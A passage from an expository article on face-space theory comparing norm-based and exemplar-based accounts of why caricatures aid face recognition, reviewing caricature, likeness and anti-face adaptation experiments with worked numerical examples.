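Valentine and colleagues report no consensus on the right measure and conclude that the role of a norm in face recognition is still an open question.

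### A caricature advantage without an average

On the Gaussian measure, the caricature and the anti-caricature in the table each have 0.29 of the veridical image's similarity to the target. If recognition depended only on similarity to the target, stored examples couldn't explain why exaggerating a face ever helps. They can explain it if recognition depends on the image's similarity to the target relative to its similarity to other stored faces.

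The veridical image is about 7 times (e²) as similar to the target as to the rival. The ratio is about 3 (e) for the anti-caricature and about 20 (e³) for the caricature. The caricature is a worse likeness of the target than the veridical image but is harder to mistake for anyone else, because it is 71 percent less similar to the target and 89 percent less similar to the rival.

Valentine discusses a rule of this kind, which Nosofsky developed for artificial categories. The chance of identifying a face depends on its similarity to the target divided by its summed similarity to all the stored faces. Under this rule, if the target and the rival are the only stored faces, a viewer would identify the anti-caricature correctly 73 percent of the time, the veridical image 88 percent and the caricature 95 percent.

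The same thing can happen when a search raises a classifier's probability for "fox" by weakening the evidence for other animals. The higher probability doesn't show that the picture represents the network's code more accurately.

In the example, the norm affects only which images count as caricatures. For a face at (x, y), the ratio is exp(2(x − y)), which increases fastest in the direction from the rival to the target. The sideways distortion at (2.5, 0) is as far from the target as the caricature, but its ratio is e⁵, about 148. The caricature helps because exaggeration happens to move the face partly away from the rival.

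If the rival were at (3, 2) instead, further from the norm than the target, the caricature would be closer to the rival than to the target, and viewers would tend to misidentify it. The anti-caricature would do best. The stored-example account therefore predicts an advantage for caricatures on average, but not for every caricature. The average advantage arises because faces are less densely packed further from the norm, so a face tends to have more rivals on its inner side than on its outer side.

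The result also depends on how similarity falls with distance. If it falls as exp(−distance), without the square, the ratios are about 1.5 for the anti-caricature, 4.1 for the veridical image and 2.6 for the caricature. The caricature still has a higher ratio than the anti-caricature, but no longer a higher one than the veridical image. With a single rival, no distortion could have a higher ratio than the veridical image under this curve, because moving an image some distance from the target increases its distance from the rival by at most the same amount.

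Encoding error can also explain the advantage without this curve. Lewis and Johnston developed an exemplar-based account using a Voronoi diagram, which divides a space into regions, each containing the points closer to one stored face than to any other. They report in *A unified account of the effects of caricaturing faces* (1999) that this approach explains many findings on caricatures without assuming a norm.

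In the example, the border between the two territories is the line x = y. The anti-caricature lies about 0.35 units from it, the veridical image 0.71 and the caricature 1.06. If encoding adds random error with a standard deviation of 1 on each dimension, and the viewer names the nearest stored face, the error rates are about 36 percent for the anti-caricature, 24 percent for the veridical image and 14 percent for the caricature. Kantner and Tanaka (2012) describe a related idea, in which each stored face has an "attractor field", the surrounding region in which other images activate that face. Faces in sparse regions have larger fields because fewer neighbors compete with them.

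Contrast with rivals does not by itself limit how far a face can be exaggerated. Adding 300 percent to the target's difference from the norm produces a face at (8, 4), which has a ratio of e⁸, about 3,000, but its similarity to the target is only e⁻⁴⁵, practically zero. Valentine's original working rule excludes this face because it requires a face to be similar enough to the stored target as well as different enough from the nearest alternative.

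Lewis tested the exemplar-based account in a more realistic setting with face-space-R, a computer model published in 2004. It generates many artificial faces with normally distributed values on each dimension and measures similarity with a Gaussian function. As Ross describes it, a familiar face activates every stored face to some degree, and the stored faces then compete until one wins. A caricature is further from the target than the undistorted image is, but it activates the target more strongly relative to the competing faces, as in the example with one rival.

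The model also predicts a best level of exaggeration, which is usually small unless the space has very many dimensions. The best level is larger for typical faces, because adding a given percentage to a typical face's difference from the norm moves it only a short way. The model also predicts that degraded images, such as line drawings, benefit from stronger caricature. According to Valentine and colleagues, Lewis fitted the model to measured caricature effects and estimated that people use 15 to 22 dimensions.

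### Why almost no face is average

A space with 15 to 22 dimensions differs a good deal from the two-dimensional diagrams usually used to illustrate face-space. If the dimensions are independent and their values normally distributed, about 39 percent of faces lie within one standard deviation of the center in two dimensions, but fewer than one in a billion do in 20. A face might easily have an average nose, but it is very unlikely to be close to average on all 20 dimensions at once.

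Burton and Vokey (1998), in *The Face-Space Typicality Paradox*, used this to explain how people rate the typicality of faces. People judge most faces to be moderately typical and very few to be extremely typical or extremely distinctive. The flat diagrams suggest that most faces should look highly typical, but a normal distribution in many dimensions predicts the ratings people give.

The center is still the densest point, but very little of the space's volume is near it. In 20 dimensions, doubling a thin shell's distance from the center while keeping its thickness the same multiplies its volume by more than 500,000. The number of faces at a given distance depends on both density and volume, and it peaks at a distance, in standard deviations, of roughly the square root of the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, the peak is about 4.4 standard deviations from the average face, and around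 two-thirds of faces lie between 3.7 and 5.1.

In Burton and Vokey's 1,000-dimensional example, nearly all faces lie about 32 standard deviations from the average. Valentine and colleagues give 1,000, which is the squared distance.

In a face space with many dimensions, density still falls steadily with distance from the center, so the explanation of distinctiveness holds. But the advantage of exaggeration becomes harder to picture as dimensions are added. A 50 percent caricature of a face at a representative distance from the average lies further out than about 89 percent of real faces in two dimensions and about 99.9 percent in 20. In 1,000 dimensions, essentially no real face would be as far from the average.

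This is a reason to be cautious about exaggerating activation vectors, which often have hundreds or thousands of entries. If those entries varied independently, exaggerating a vector's difference from the average by 50 percent would put it well outside the range of ordinary inputs. Activations are usually correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of units, and we would need to measure that number to know how serious the problem is.

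The number of dimensions also matters to the exemplar-based account, because that account relies on competition from neighbors. Pincus and Suchow argue in *An empirical estimate of the dimensionality of face space* that face-space must have relatively few dimensions because most people have many unrelated lookalikes. In a space with very many dimensions, even a face's nearest neighbor would be far away.

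### Where the predictions differ

Both accounts predict that caricatures should be easier to recognize than anti-caricatures, but they differ on details such as how far exaggeration should help. Ross reasons that if direction identifies a face and a longer vector strengthens the response, as in the norm-based account, recognition should keep improving until the image stops looking like a face. An exemplar-based model usually predicts that the benefit ends much sooner. The norm-based prediction is less secure because few researchers have built and tested working norm-based models.

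The accounts also differ on the direction in which exaggeration should help. Under norm-based coding, it should help to move the target face directly away from the average face, whereas under exemplar-based coding, it should help to move the target away from whichever stored faces the viewer might confuse with it.

Lewis and Johnston tested this with peak shift, an effect from research on discrimination learning. A learner trained to respond to one stimulus but not to a similar one may later respond most strongly to a third that exaggerates how the first differs from the second. In *Are caricatures special?* (1999), participants learned to respond to one of two similar faces and not to the other. They then saw computer-made blends of the two, including some that exaggerated the differences between them. Their responses peaked away from the face they had learned not to respond to.

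Gaussian similarity can produce such a shift without an average face. If the strength of a response is the similarity to the target minus the similarity to the rival, then for the two faces in the table it peaks beyond the target by about a tenth of the distance between them. Lewis and Johnston concluded that the caricature advantage is an ordinary peak shift away from more typical faces. Their experiment shows that a particular rival can produce a caricature-like effect, but it doesn't rule out that a norm also contributes, especially for faces that people know from everyday life and have never had to distinguish from one similar face.

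Faces cluster by sex, ethnicity and age. An exemplar-based account reflects these groups automatically because stored faces are denser within each cluster. It therefore predicts that a caricature should work best when it exaggerates a face relative to the average of its own group. A norm-based account can make the same prediction only by adding a separate norm for each group, which Ross considers less economical.

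Rhodes and colleagues devised a more direct test with "lateral" distortions, which move every point on a drawn face at right angles to its difference from the norm. A 50 percent lateral changes the drawing as much as a 50 percent caricature or anti-caricature does. But it increases the face's distance from the norm by only about 12 percent, so its distinctiveness should fall between theirs.

If recognition depends only on distinctiveness and the amount of distortion, laterals should be harder to recognize than caricatures but easier than anti-caricatures. If direction from the norm also matters, laterals could be the hardest of all, because only they change it. Finding laterals harder to recognize than anti-caricatures would therefore favor the account in which faces are coded relative to a norm. The opposite result would be less decisive, because the laterals' greater distinctiveness might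 outweigh the harm from changing direction.

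## Experiments on recognizing caricatures and anti-caricatures

To test these predictions, researchers need pictures whose distance from the norm they can set exactly. Susan Brennan wrote a computer program for this in the early 1980s, and most later experiments use it or something similar. These experiments show fairly consistently that people recognize caricatures better than anti-caricatures. It is much less clear whether people recognize caricatures better than accurate pictures, or whether they remember faces as more extreme than they are.

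### How the caricature generator works

Brennan's caricature generator starts from a digitized photograph of a face. As Rhodes, Brennan and Carey describe it, an operator marks 169 points, such as the tip of the nose, by eye, and the program joins them with smooth curves into 37 lines. Every face has the same points in the same order, so each point has a counterpart on every other face. If hair hides an ear, the operator estimates where the ear's line would run, and the program stores the line without drawing it.

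The program then scales and shifts the drawing until its pupils line up with those of a norm, an average of faces of the same sex. It measures each point's distance and direction from the matching point on the norm, multiplies that difference by a chosen fraction, and adds the result to the point's position. If the tip of the nose is 4 millimeters lower than the norm's, a 50 percent caricature moves it 2 millimeters further down, and a 50 percent anti-caricature moves it 2 millimeters up.

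The program computes the exaggerated drawing directly, whereas an activation caricature requires a search. It enlarges all the differences in proportion, so the drawing can't drift toward whichever feature is easiest to enlarge. But this guarantees the right proportions only in the drawing, not in the viewer's mind, so Rhodes and colleagues had to assume that faces are distributed the same way in the space of marked points as in the viewer's face-space. The program also has nothing like a natural-image prior to keep the result looking like a face, so at high settings part of the lower lip can end up above the upper lip, or an eye above its eyebrow.

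Each caricature has a matching anti-caricature, which differs from the veridical drawing by the same amount in the opposite direction. This makes the anti-caricature an essential control. If people recognized a caricature as well as the veridical drawing, the exaggeration might have made up for the harm done by distorting the face, or people might not notice distortions of that size. If they recognize the anti-caricature less well than the caricature, the direction of the distortion must matter. That would show that people use a face's differences from the norm, or something closely related to them. Enlarging those differences helps only if people also recognize the caricature better than the veridical drawing.

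### Faster naming of familiar people

Rhodes, Brennan and Carey tested 20 graduate students in Stanford's psychology department on drawings of 18 people from the same department. Each student saw one drawing of each person, of which six were veridical, six were 50 percent caricatures and six were 50 percent anti-caricatures. The student lifted a sheet of cardboard to reveal each drawing and had up to a minute to name the person, timed by stopwatch.

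Students took an average of 3.2 seconds to name a caricature correctly, 6.4 seconds for a veridical drawing and 12.3 seconds for an anti-caricature. They named 33 percent of the caricatures, 38 percent of the veridical drawings and 27 percent of the anti-caricatures, but these differences were not significant. The program had used two norms, one averaged from three faces that other students had rated as highly typical and one averaged from all the faces of the same sex in the experiment. The choice of norm made no detectable difference to naming.

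The difference in speed is large but rests on little data. A student who named a third of six drawings contributed only two response times to each average. The advantage of caricatures over veridical drawings was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p < 0.025), and the evidence for the advantage of veridical drawings over anti-caricatures was stronger (p < 0.005).

The drawings, which had no shading, hair color or skin texture, were also hard to recognize. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey cite an earlier study in which people recognized famous faces 90 percent of the time from photographs, 47 percent from detailed line drawings and 23 percent from outlines. One student, an amateur artist who often drew faces, did far better than the rest, naming all of the caricatures, 83 percent of the veridical drawings and half of the anti-caricatures.

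After the naming test, the students saw seven drawings of each person, ranging from a 75 percent anti-caricature to a 75 percent caricature, and judged how good a likeness each one was. The drawings they chose as best were exaggerated by about 16 percent on average. They rated the 25 percent caricatures and the veridical drawings about equally. They had named the 50 percent caricatures twice as fast as the veridical drawings, but rated them no better as likenesses with one of the norms and significantly worse with the other.

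A second experiment tested 20 undergraduates who did not know the people drawn. Half compared the drawings directly with photographs, and half studied the photographs for a minute and then judged the drawings from memory. The average rating was 4.12 for the veridical drawings, 3.75 for the 25 percent anti-caricatures and 3.29 for the 25 percent caricatures, but the difference between the last two was not significant. The undergraduates also showed no clear preference when asked which of the two was more similar to the veridical drawing. Caricatures and anti-caricatures therefore look about equally inaccurate to people who don't know the face.

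### Naming, likeness and matching

These experiments used three measures that people often confuse. Naming a face means picking one person out of everyone the viewer knows. Judging a likeness from memory means deciding how closely a picture resembles the face the viewer remembers. Matching a drawing to a photograph requires no long-term memory of the person, so it can show whether the drawing is accurate but not how the viewer would remember the face.

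How quickly viewers name a caricature is weak evidence about what they remember, because the stored-example account can explain fast naming even if their memory is perfectly accurate. Their judgments of likeness are more relevant, because they can judge one face without having to rule out others.

But likeness judgments don't directly measure memory. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey told the students that a good likeness meant a recognizable one, so some may have judged how easily they could name the drawing. *Not the norm* (Balas, Sandford and Ritchie, 2023) also distinguishes a picture's likeness to a familiar person from its similarity to that person's average appearance.

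Rhodes, Brennan and Carey considered two explanations for why people named caricatures quickly: either memory exaggerates what is distinctive about a face, or memory is accurate and caricatures bring it to mind more easily. They leaned toward the first because the undergraduates who didn't know the faces preferred undistorted drawings. They argued that familiarity shouldn't matter if caricatures were just better at bringing accurate memories to mind.

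This argument is weak because it compares different tasks. The undergraduates compared drawings with photographs they had just seen. They never had to tell one person from another, which is the task a caricature should help with. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey acknowledged that a recognition test would have been stronger evidence.

O'Toole and colleagues varied the level of caricature separately when people studied faces and when they later tried to recognize them. People correctly recognized more of the studied faces mainly when those faces had been made more distinctive during study. Making faces more distinctive at test substantially reduced false alarms, in which people say they recognize a face they never studied. So exaggeration can improve recognition by helping people reject faces they haven't studied, even if they don't remember faces in exaggerated form.

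### Testing sideways distortions

Rhodes and colleagues used lateral distortions to test whether direction from the norm matters. Twenty-four students named drawings of 28 famous faces, with a list of the possible names in front of them. All the distortions were at the 50 percent level.

| Drawing | Named correctly | Average naming time | Rated distinctiveness, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricature | 56.2% | 3.3 s | 4.6 |
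| Veridical drawing | 53.8% | 3.0 s | 4.5 |
| Lateral | 46.7% | 3.6 s | 4.2 |
| Anti-caricature | 32.7% | 4.1 s | 3.8 |

The caricatures did not differ significantly from the undistorted drawings in accuracy or speed, so the experiment did not reproduce the speed advantage found in 1987. The students saw seven versions of each face and could have learned from repetition. But when Rhodes and colleagues counted only the first version of each face that a student saw, the order of accuracy was the same.

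Students recognized laterals better than anti-caricatures, the less decisive of the two possible results. Carey had previously found the opposite, which would have favored norm-based coding, but had not scaled the faces properly to match the norm, so the laterals were more distorted than intended.

Rhodes and colleagues then compared how well different properties of a drawing predicted accuracy after accounting for the others. Rated distinctiveness had a partial correlation of 0.72 with accuracy. Neither distance from the norm nor being off the line between the norm and the original face made a significant separate contribution. Among equally distinctive faces, students named those closer to the norm faster, which is the opposite of what norm-based coding predicts.

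The 0.72 may be too high, because the same students named the drawings and rated them a week later, so their ratings may reflect how easily they had recognized the faces. In a second experiment, which used separate raters and newly learned faces, the partial correlation was 0.27. The results still favor coding without a norm, but they don't rule out norm-based coding, which also predicts that distinctiveness matters.

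In a task that didn't involve naming, Lewis and Johnston (1998, *Understanding caricatures of faces*) asked participants which image seemed to have changed least from the veridical face. Participants chose caricatures over anti-caricatures but showed no preference between anti-caricatures and oblique caricatures, which move a face at an angle to the line from the norm. Extrapolating from the oblique images, they estimated that pure laterals would look closer to the original than anti-caricatures do. These findings agree with the naming results, but the task can't show that any distortion improves on the veridical face, because it uses that face as the standard.

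In their second experiment, Rhodes and colleagues also tested whether the caricature effect is specific to faces. Forty-eight students learned names for 28 unfamiliar faces and 28 irregular four-sided shapes. The program exaggerated the shapes relative to a square. At the 50 percent level, caricatures did better than anti-caricatures for both faces and shapes, while 25 percent distortions were too subtle to produce a significant difference. So the effect doesn't depend on a face-specific mechanism, which makes it more plausible that a similar effect could occur in artificial networks.

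The undistorted shapes had a large advantage over the distorted ones, but the undistorted faces did not. Students had learned the shapes from the same drawings used in the test, but had learned the faces from photographs and were tested on drawings. Caricatures of faces may therefore compete well partly because even an undistorted drawing is a poor copy of what people learned.

### From line drawings to photographs

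Later programs could exaggerate photographs. Benson and Perrett (1991), in *Perception and Recognition of Photographic Quality Facial Caricatures*, moved the features of seven famous faces away from their average positions and stretched the surrounding image to fit. People rated the likeness of versions ranging from a 32 percent anti-caricature to a 32 percent caricature. The estimated best likeness was exaggerated by only 4.4 percent on average. People preferred exaggeration more strongly for faces they knew better.

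In some experiments, people have identified photographic caricatures more accurately than undistorted images. Lee, Byatt and Rhodes (2000) reported this result in *Caricature effects, distinctiveness, and identification*, and also found that people rated the caricatures as more distinctive. They used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a map so that similar items lie close together, to locate the pictures in viewers' face-space. Caricatures were further from the center and in less crowded regions than undistorted images, while anti-caricatures were closer to the center and in more crowded regions. A model that used only these positions predicted how well people identified the faces.

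This supports the assumption that exaggerating the marked points moves a face outward in the viewer's face-space. It doesn't show whether the brain uses a norm, because the caricatures differed from the other images in both distance and density.

Lee and Perrett (2000), in *Manipulation of colour and shape information and its consequence upon recognition*, showed particularly clearly that a picture can be good for identifying someone without being what viewers consider a good likeness. When photographs appeared very briefly, people recognized caricatures with shape exaggerated by about 40 percent more accurately than unaltered images. But when people adjusted a face themselves to find the best likeness, they chose a slight anti-caricature for shape and a mild exaggeration for color and contrast.

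The advantage also depends on how long the image is visible. *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions* (Itz, Schweinberger and Kaufmann, 2016) reports that Lee and Perrett found an advantage for shape caricatures only when the image appeared for 33 milliseconds, and for color caricatures at 67 and 100 milliseconds. It also describes a 2008 study by Kaufmann and Schweinberger that used photographs of celebrities and people the participants knew personally, and found no difference in response times between shape caricatures and veridical images.

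Itz and colleagues showed 31 people photographs of 96 famous and 96 unfamiliar faces. They exaggerated shape, color or both by 15, 30 or 45 percent, and participants had up to 1.5 seconds to decide whether each face was familiar. Exaggerating shape by 45 percent made little difference for famous faces. Accuracy was 90.1 percent, compared with 91.5 percent for the undistorted photographs, and the average response time was 651 milliseconds, compared with 656.

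Shape caricatures of unfamiliar faces had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. People correctly rejected 97.7 percent of the undistorted faces, 96.4 percent of the faces caricatured by 15 percent, and about 98.4 percent of those in the two stronger caricature conditions. The stronger caricatures therefore improved accuracy by only about 0.7 percentage points, and the weakest ones reduced it. The gain also shows only that people became slightly better at deciding they didn't know a face, which fits O'Toole's finding that distinctiveness at test reduces false alarms.

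*The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces* describes earlier work that seems to conflict with this finding, in which caricatures lost their recognition advantage when faces were relatively unfamiliar. But the findings may be compatible, because recognizing a person seen only a few times is a different task from rejecting a stranger.

Brief exposure doesn't reliably give caricatures an advantage either. Craik (2012), in *The Caricaturing and Prototype Effect on Famous Face Identification*, asked people whether a name matched a famous face that appeared for 200 or 50 milliseconds. Photographic caricatures gave no advantage at either duration, and exaggerating faces by 60 percent reduced performance. The task may have been easier because people knew from the name which face to check for, and 50 milliseconds may still be too long for an advantage to appear. But the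 result makes it harder to generalize the 33-millisecond advantage to other brief exposures.

### Why likeness settings disagree

If people remembered faces as exaggerated, they should consistently choose caricatures as the best likeness. They often do for line drawings, but results for photographs are mixed, and several experiments have found a preference for anti-caricatures.

Hancock and Little (2011), in *Adaptation may cause some of the face caricature effect*, noted that a caricature exaggerates everything that differs from the norm, including incidental details of the photograph. If the person's head is slightly turned, the caricature exaggerates the turn and distorts the face, and viewers may choose a weaker exaggeration to avoid this. An activation caricature made from a single photograph of an animal has a similar problem, since it can strengthen the network's response to the lighting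 and background as well as to the animal.

Hancock and Little therefore blended ten photographs of each of 20 celebrities, which should cancel out many of these accidents. Thirty-four students chose the best likeness from 11 versions, ranging from a 30 percent anti-caricature to a 30 percent caricature. On average, they chose a 9.5 percent anti-caricature.

Adaptation can push the choice toward exaggeration. Looking at a face for several seconds temporarily makes its distinctive features seem weaker, so someone adjusting a picture may exaggerate it to compensate. Hancock and Little tried to counteract this by placing an average face next to the picture for half of the celebrities. With the average face present, the mean choice was a 14.4 percent anti-caricature, 4.9 percentage points further than without it. This difference is about as large as the preference for caricatures that Benson and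 Perrett reported in 1991, though Hancock and Little think the match is probably a coincidence. Students always completed the trials with the average face last, but their choices showed little sign of a steady drift over time.

The table gives the average exaggeration people chose as the best likeness in this and other experiments, including two that Hancock and Little describe. Benson and Perrett (1994) used line drawings of celebrities. Allen, Brady and Tredoux (2009) took photographs under controlled conditions and had people adjust pictures of themselves and close friends.

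| Experiment | Pictures and what changed | Best likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodes, Brennan and Carey | Outlines of colleagues, shape | +16% |
| Benson and Perrett, 1994 | Line drawings of celebrities, shape | +42% |
| Benson and Perrett, 1991 | Photographs of celebrities, shape | +4.4% |
| Lee and Perrett | Photographs of celebrities, shape | −8.2% |
| Lee and Perrett | Photographs of celebrities, color | +14.5% |
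| Allen, Brady and Tredoux | Photographs of self and friends, shape | −13.9% |
| Hancock and Little | Blended photographs of celebrities, shape and color | −9.5% |

The negative settings don't show that memory makes faces more average, because people may prefer anti-caricatures for other reasons. Hancock and Little asked 21 women to rate the attractiveness of veridical images of the celebrities, and of caricatures and anti-caricatures with shape changed by 12 percent. The anti-caricatures averaged 4.54 out of 7, the veridical images 4.34 and the caricatures 4.10. Another 12 people guessed the celebrities' ages, averaging 31.8 years for the anti-caricatures, 34.1 for the veridical images and 33.7 for the caricatures. Someone with an accurate memory of a celebrity might therefore choose an anti-caricature because it looks more attractive, or because they remember the celebrity from a few years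 earlier.

In *Personally familiar faces*, Bülthoff and Zhao (2019) found another possible source of bias. They scanned the faces of ten male colleagues in 3D and asked 38 coworkers to pick the real face from 11 versions. For one set, they blended the face with those of two strangers in steps of 10 percent. For another, they made caricatures and anti-caricatures of up to 50 percent, changing both shape and skin texture.

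When the alternatives were blends with strangers, people chose the real face most often and erred about equally often in either direction. When the alternatives were caricatures and anti-caricatures, the most common choice was a 20 percent anti-caricature. In a second experiment, with seven female colleagues, the most common choice was a 30 percent anti-caricature. The table gives averages instead, and the average choices in these experiments were closer to the real face, at about 9 percent anti-caricature for the men and 18 percent for the women.

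This could mean that people remember familiar faces as too close to the norm but otherwise accurately. Bülthoff and Zhao suggest a simpler explanation. Exaggerating skin texture made it unnaturally blotchy, while anti-caricatures had smoother skin. In a follow-up study that changed only shape, people mostly chose the true face.

These studies suggest that people remember familiar faces fairly accurately, although none of them measures memory directly. They weaken the second premise of the caricature argument. People use what is distinctive about a face, but they don't usually judge an exaggerated photograph to be closer to what they remember. Any advantage in identifying caricatures therefore probably comes more from telling people apart than from matching an exaggerated memory.

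### Why poor images favor caricatures

Valentine and colleagues point out that caricatures improve recognition most when faces are shown as line drawings or very briefly, and they consider it unresolved whether the effect is real or an artifact. One reason to expect this pattern is that people already recognize clear photographs of familiar faces so well that caricatures can improve recognition only slightly.

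In the earlier example with one stored rival, encoding errors with a standard deviation of 1, as a poor image might cause, gave the caricature an error rate 10 percentage points below the veridical image's. If a clear photograph reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, the error rates fall to about 12 percent for the anti-caricature, 0.9 percent for the veridical image and 0.02 percent for the caricature. The caricature's advantage over the veridical image shrinks to less than 1 percentage point, while the anti-caricature is still about 11 points worse than the veridical image. This could explain why some studies find that caricatures do better than anti-caricatures but not better than veridical images.

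Lee and Perrett argued that exaggerating shape helps people recognize a face when information is limited, as in a line drawing without color or an image shown briefly. A viewer who can't use color or skin texture has to rely more on shape, so making the shape more distinctive should help more.

*Caricaturing faces to improve identity recognition in low vision simulations* applied caricaturing to images that simulate vision loss. Caricaturing made different people's faces look less alike in blurred images, simulations of bionic eyes and clear images. Caricatures based on 68 automatically placed points were about half as effective as those based on 147 points placed by hand.

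However, the study measured how different two faces looked, not whether viewers could name them. Exaggerating two faces by 50 percent relative to the same norm makes them geometrically 50 percent further apart. The ratings show that viewers can see this increase even in poor images, which could help them tell people apart in everyday life, but they are not evidence that the exaggerated faces are closer to what viewers remember.

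A more practical test uses police composites, which are pictures of suspects that witnesses construct from memory. People who know the suspect often fail to recognize them. *Understanding the multi-frame caricature advantage for recognising facial composites* (Frowd, Skelton and colleagues) describes earlier work in which people named 28.8 percent of ordinary composites but 42.4 percent when they saw each one at a range of levels, from a 30 percent anti-caricature to a 30 percent caricature. Showing a single level of caricature did not improve naming overall, because the best level for the same composite varied from viewer to viewer.

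Frowd and colleagues then tested caricatures and anti-caricatures separately, with 56 people and 18 composites of celebrities. Compared with a static composite, an animation of only the caricatures multiplied the odds of a correct name by about 1.6, and an animation of the full range multiplied them by about 2.4. An animation of only the anti-caricatures gave no significant improvement. In the earlier work, however, viewers had tended to judge slight anti-caricatures to be the better likenesses, preferring a level of about −10 percent for composites assembled from separate features. One possible reason is that moving a composite toward the norm makes its errors less noticeable.

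Frowd and colleagues conclude that witnesses usually construct composites that are too close to the average face. If so, exaggeration may help by correcting this error. For example, if a composite shows only 80 percent of each difference between the suspect and the average face, exaggerating it by 25 percent restores the full differences (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the caricature of the composite is an accurate picture of the suspect. This benefit gives no reason to exaggerate a picture that is already accurate.

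## What adaptation and neuron recordings say about the two accounts

Naming a face comes at the end of a long process, and the two accounts often predict the same result for it. Aftereffects and recordings from single neurons give more direct evidence of how faces are encoded. Aftereffects seemed to establish that the code uses a norm, until researchers built working models of both accounts. The recordings show that many face cells respond more strongly as a face becomes more extreme, but also that such a cell's response can be unaffected by most of the differences between faces.

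### The anti-face experiment

Looking at one thing for a while changes how the next thing looks. After staring at a tilted line, people see a vertical line as tilted the other way. *Visual adaptation and face perception* (Webster and MacLeod, 2011) reviews similar aftereffects for faces. After people look at a male face, for example, a face halfway between male and female looks more feminine. The simplest explanation is that neurons that responded strongly to the first image respond less for a time, so other neurons contribute a larger share of the activity. The pattern of aftereffects can therefore show how neurons divide up face-space.

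*The Importance of Formalizing Computational Models of Face Adaptation Aftereffects* (Ross and Palmeri, 2016) describes as classic a 2001 experiment by Leopold and colleagues. Participants learned to name four faces, then saw faces at various points on the line between the average face and each of the four, for a fifth of a second each. On average, they could identify a person from a face with only 11 percent of that person's difference from the average face.

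Each person also had an anti-face on the opposite side of the average. If Adam has a wide jaw and close-set eyes, anti-Adam has a narrow jaw and wide-set eyes. Anti-faces look like ordinary people.

After participants looked at the matching anti-face for five seconds, the threshold fell by 12.5 percentage points, from 11 percent to slightly below zero, meaning they saw Adam even in faces that contained nothing of him. They gave the average face the matching name more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Looking at someone else's anti-face made Adam harder to identify, while looking at the average face had little effect.

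The aftereffect also persisted when eye movements shifted the image by up to six degrees of visual angle, so it can't come only from neurons that each respond to a small part of the visual field.

### Two opposed pools or many narrow channels

Leopold and colleagues concluded that the average face has a special role in how people perceive other faces. But Adam lies directly opposite anti-Adam, so any shift in perception away from anti-Adam would make the average face look more like Adam, whether or not the brain uses a norm. Rhodes and Jeffery added a control for this in 2006. According to *Changing Faces*, by Ross, Hancock and Lewis, people rated some of the adapting faces as just as dissimilar to the target as its anti-face was, but these faces did not lie directly opposite the target across the norm. They produced a smaller aftereffect.

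The favored explanation was that two opposed pools of neurons code each dimension of face-space. For eye height, one pool responds more the higher the eyes are, and the other responds more the lower they are. The average face activates both equally. Suppose a face whose eyes are x units above average produces a response of 50 + 10x in the first pool and 50 − 10x in the second. Suppose also that the brain estimates eye height by dividing the difference between the two responses by their sum.

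A face at 3 then produces a response of 80 in the first pool and 20 in the second. If adaptation weakens each pool in proportion to its response, adapting to this face might weaken the first by 20 percent and the second by 5 percent. The average face now produces 40 and 47.5, so its eyes look too low. The face at 3 looks like one at about 2.7, and a more extreme face at 4 looks like one at about 3.8. Every face shifts in the same direction, which researchers call renormalization. Adapting to the average face weakens both pools equally, so it doesn't change how faces look.

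In a multichannel code, by contrast, many groups of neurons, called channels, each respond to a narrow range of eye heights. Looking at the face at 3 mainly weakens the channels around 3. This causes local repulsion, in which a face at 2 looks lower than before and a face at 4 looks higher, but the face at 3 looks the same.

Susilo and colleagues (2010) equate norm-based coding with two pools of neurons and exemplar-based coding with many narrowly tuned channels, and they call the evidence for two pools conclusive. If that equivalence holds, aftereffects support the caricature argument, because the pools respond most strongly to extreme faces and respond equally to the average face.

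### An exemplar model with the same aftereffects

Ross, Deroche and Palmeri (2014), in *Not Just the Norm*, challenged this by building an exemplar-based model and running it on the anti-face task. The model represents each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. They generated these points either at random from a bell curve or from the main ways real face images vary. Each point activates stored faces, with closer ones activated more strongly. These activations feed into four outputs, one for each name. The model learns the names by adjusting its connections after each error, much as participants learned the four faces before the experiment.

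Adaptation temporarily lowers the maximum response of each stored face, with a larger drop for faces closer to the adapting one. No part of the model represents the average.

A small example shows how the aftereffect can arise anyway. Suppose four stored faces lie at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and each responds to a viewed face with strength exp(−distance²/8). The average face at (0, 0) activates all four equally, at 0.61. Suppose the viewer then adapts to the face at (−2, 0), which reduces each stored face's response by a fraction equal to half its similarity to that face, calculated with the same formula. The stored face at (−2, 0) loses 50 percent of its response, those at (0, 2) and (0, −2) lose 18 percent, and the one at (2, 0) loses 7 percent.

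The average face then produces a response of 0.30 from the stored face at (−2, 0), 0.49 from each of the two at the sides, and 0.57 from the one at (2, 0). The strongest response comes from the face directly across the norm, so the average now looks most like that person. The norm matters only because the stored faces happen to surround it.

The example is also consistent with Rhodes and Jeffery's control. A face at (0, −3.46) is as far from the target at (2, 0) as the anti-face is. But after adaptation to it, the average face most strongly activates the stored face at (0, 2), not the one at (2, 0). Any adapting face that is as far from the target as the anti-face, but off the line through the target and the norm, is further from the norm than the anti-face is. It therefore tends to weaken fewer of the stored faces that an average-looking test face activates.

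Ross, Deroche and Palmeri compared their exemplar-based model with a two-pool model and a more traditional norm-based one, in which each cell responds according to a face's direction and distance from the norm. They tested the models against the 2001 results, Rhodes and Jeffery's results, and related data that Leopold and Bondar published in 2005. All three models reproduced the 2001 results, but the traditional model, which used a norm most literally, was the only one that didn't reproduce Rhodes and Jeffery's.

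Ross and Palmeri explain that in a space with many dimensions, a stored face can respond broadly on each dimension and still cover only a small part of the whole space. Broad channels seem unable to distinguish faces because researchers usually draw them on a single dimension, where each one covers much of the range. Exemplar-based coding therefore doesn't require narrow channels, so evidence against narrow channels doesn't count against it.

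There is a precedent in research on categories. In studies by Posner and Keele around 1970, people learned to classify distorted versions of a dot pattern. They later classified the undistorted pattern, which they had never seen, better than new distortions. This seemed to show that people form an average, but models that stored only individual examples later produced the same result.

The exemplar-based model's success is less impressive because the model has adjustable settings, including the number of dimensions, the breadth of the stored faces' responses and the strength of adaptation. But Ross and Palmeri report that the qualitative pattern held across a wide range of settings, except where adaptation had no significant effect. So the anti-face aftereffect doesn't require a stored norm, though the brain may still have one.

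### Testing faces beyond the adapting face

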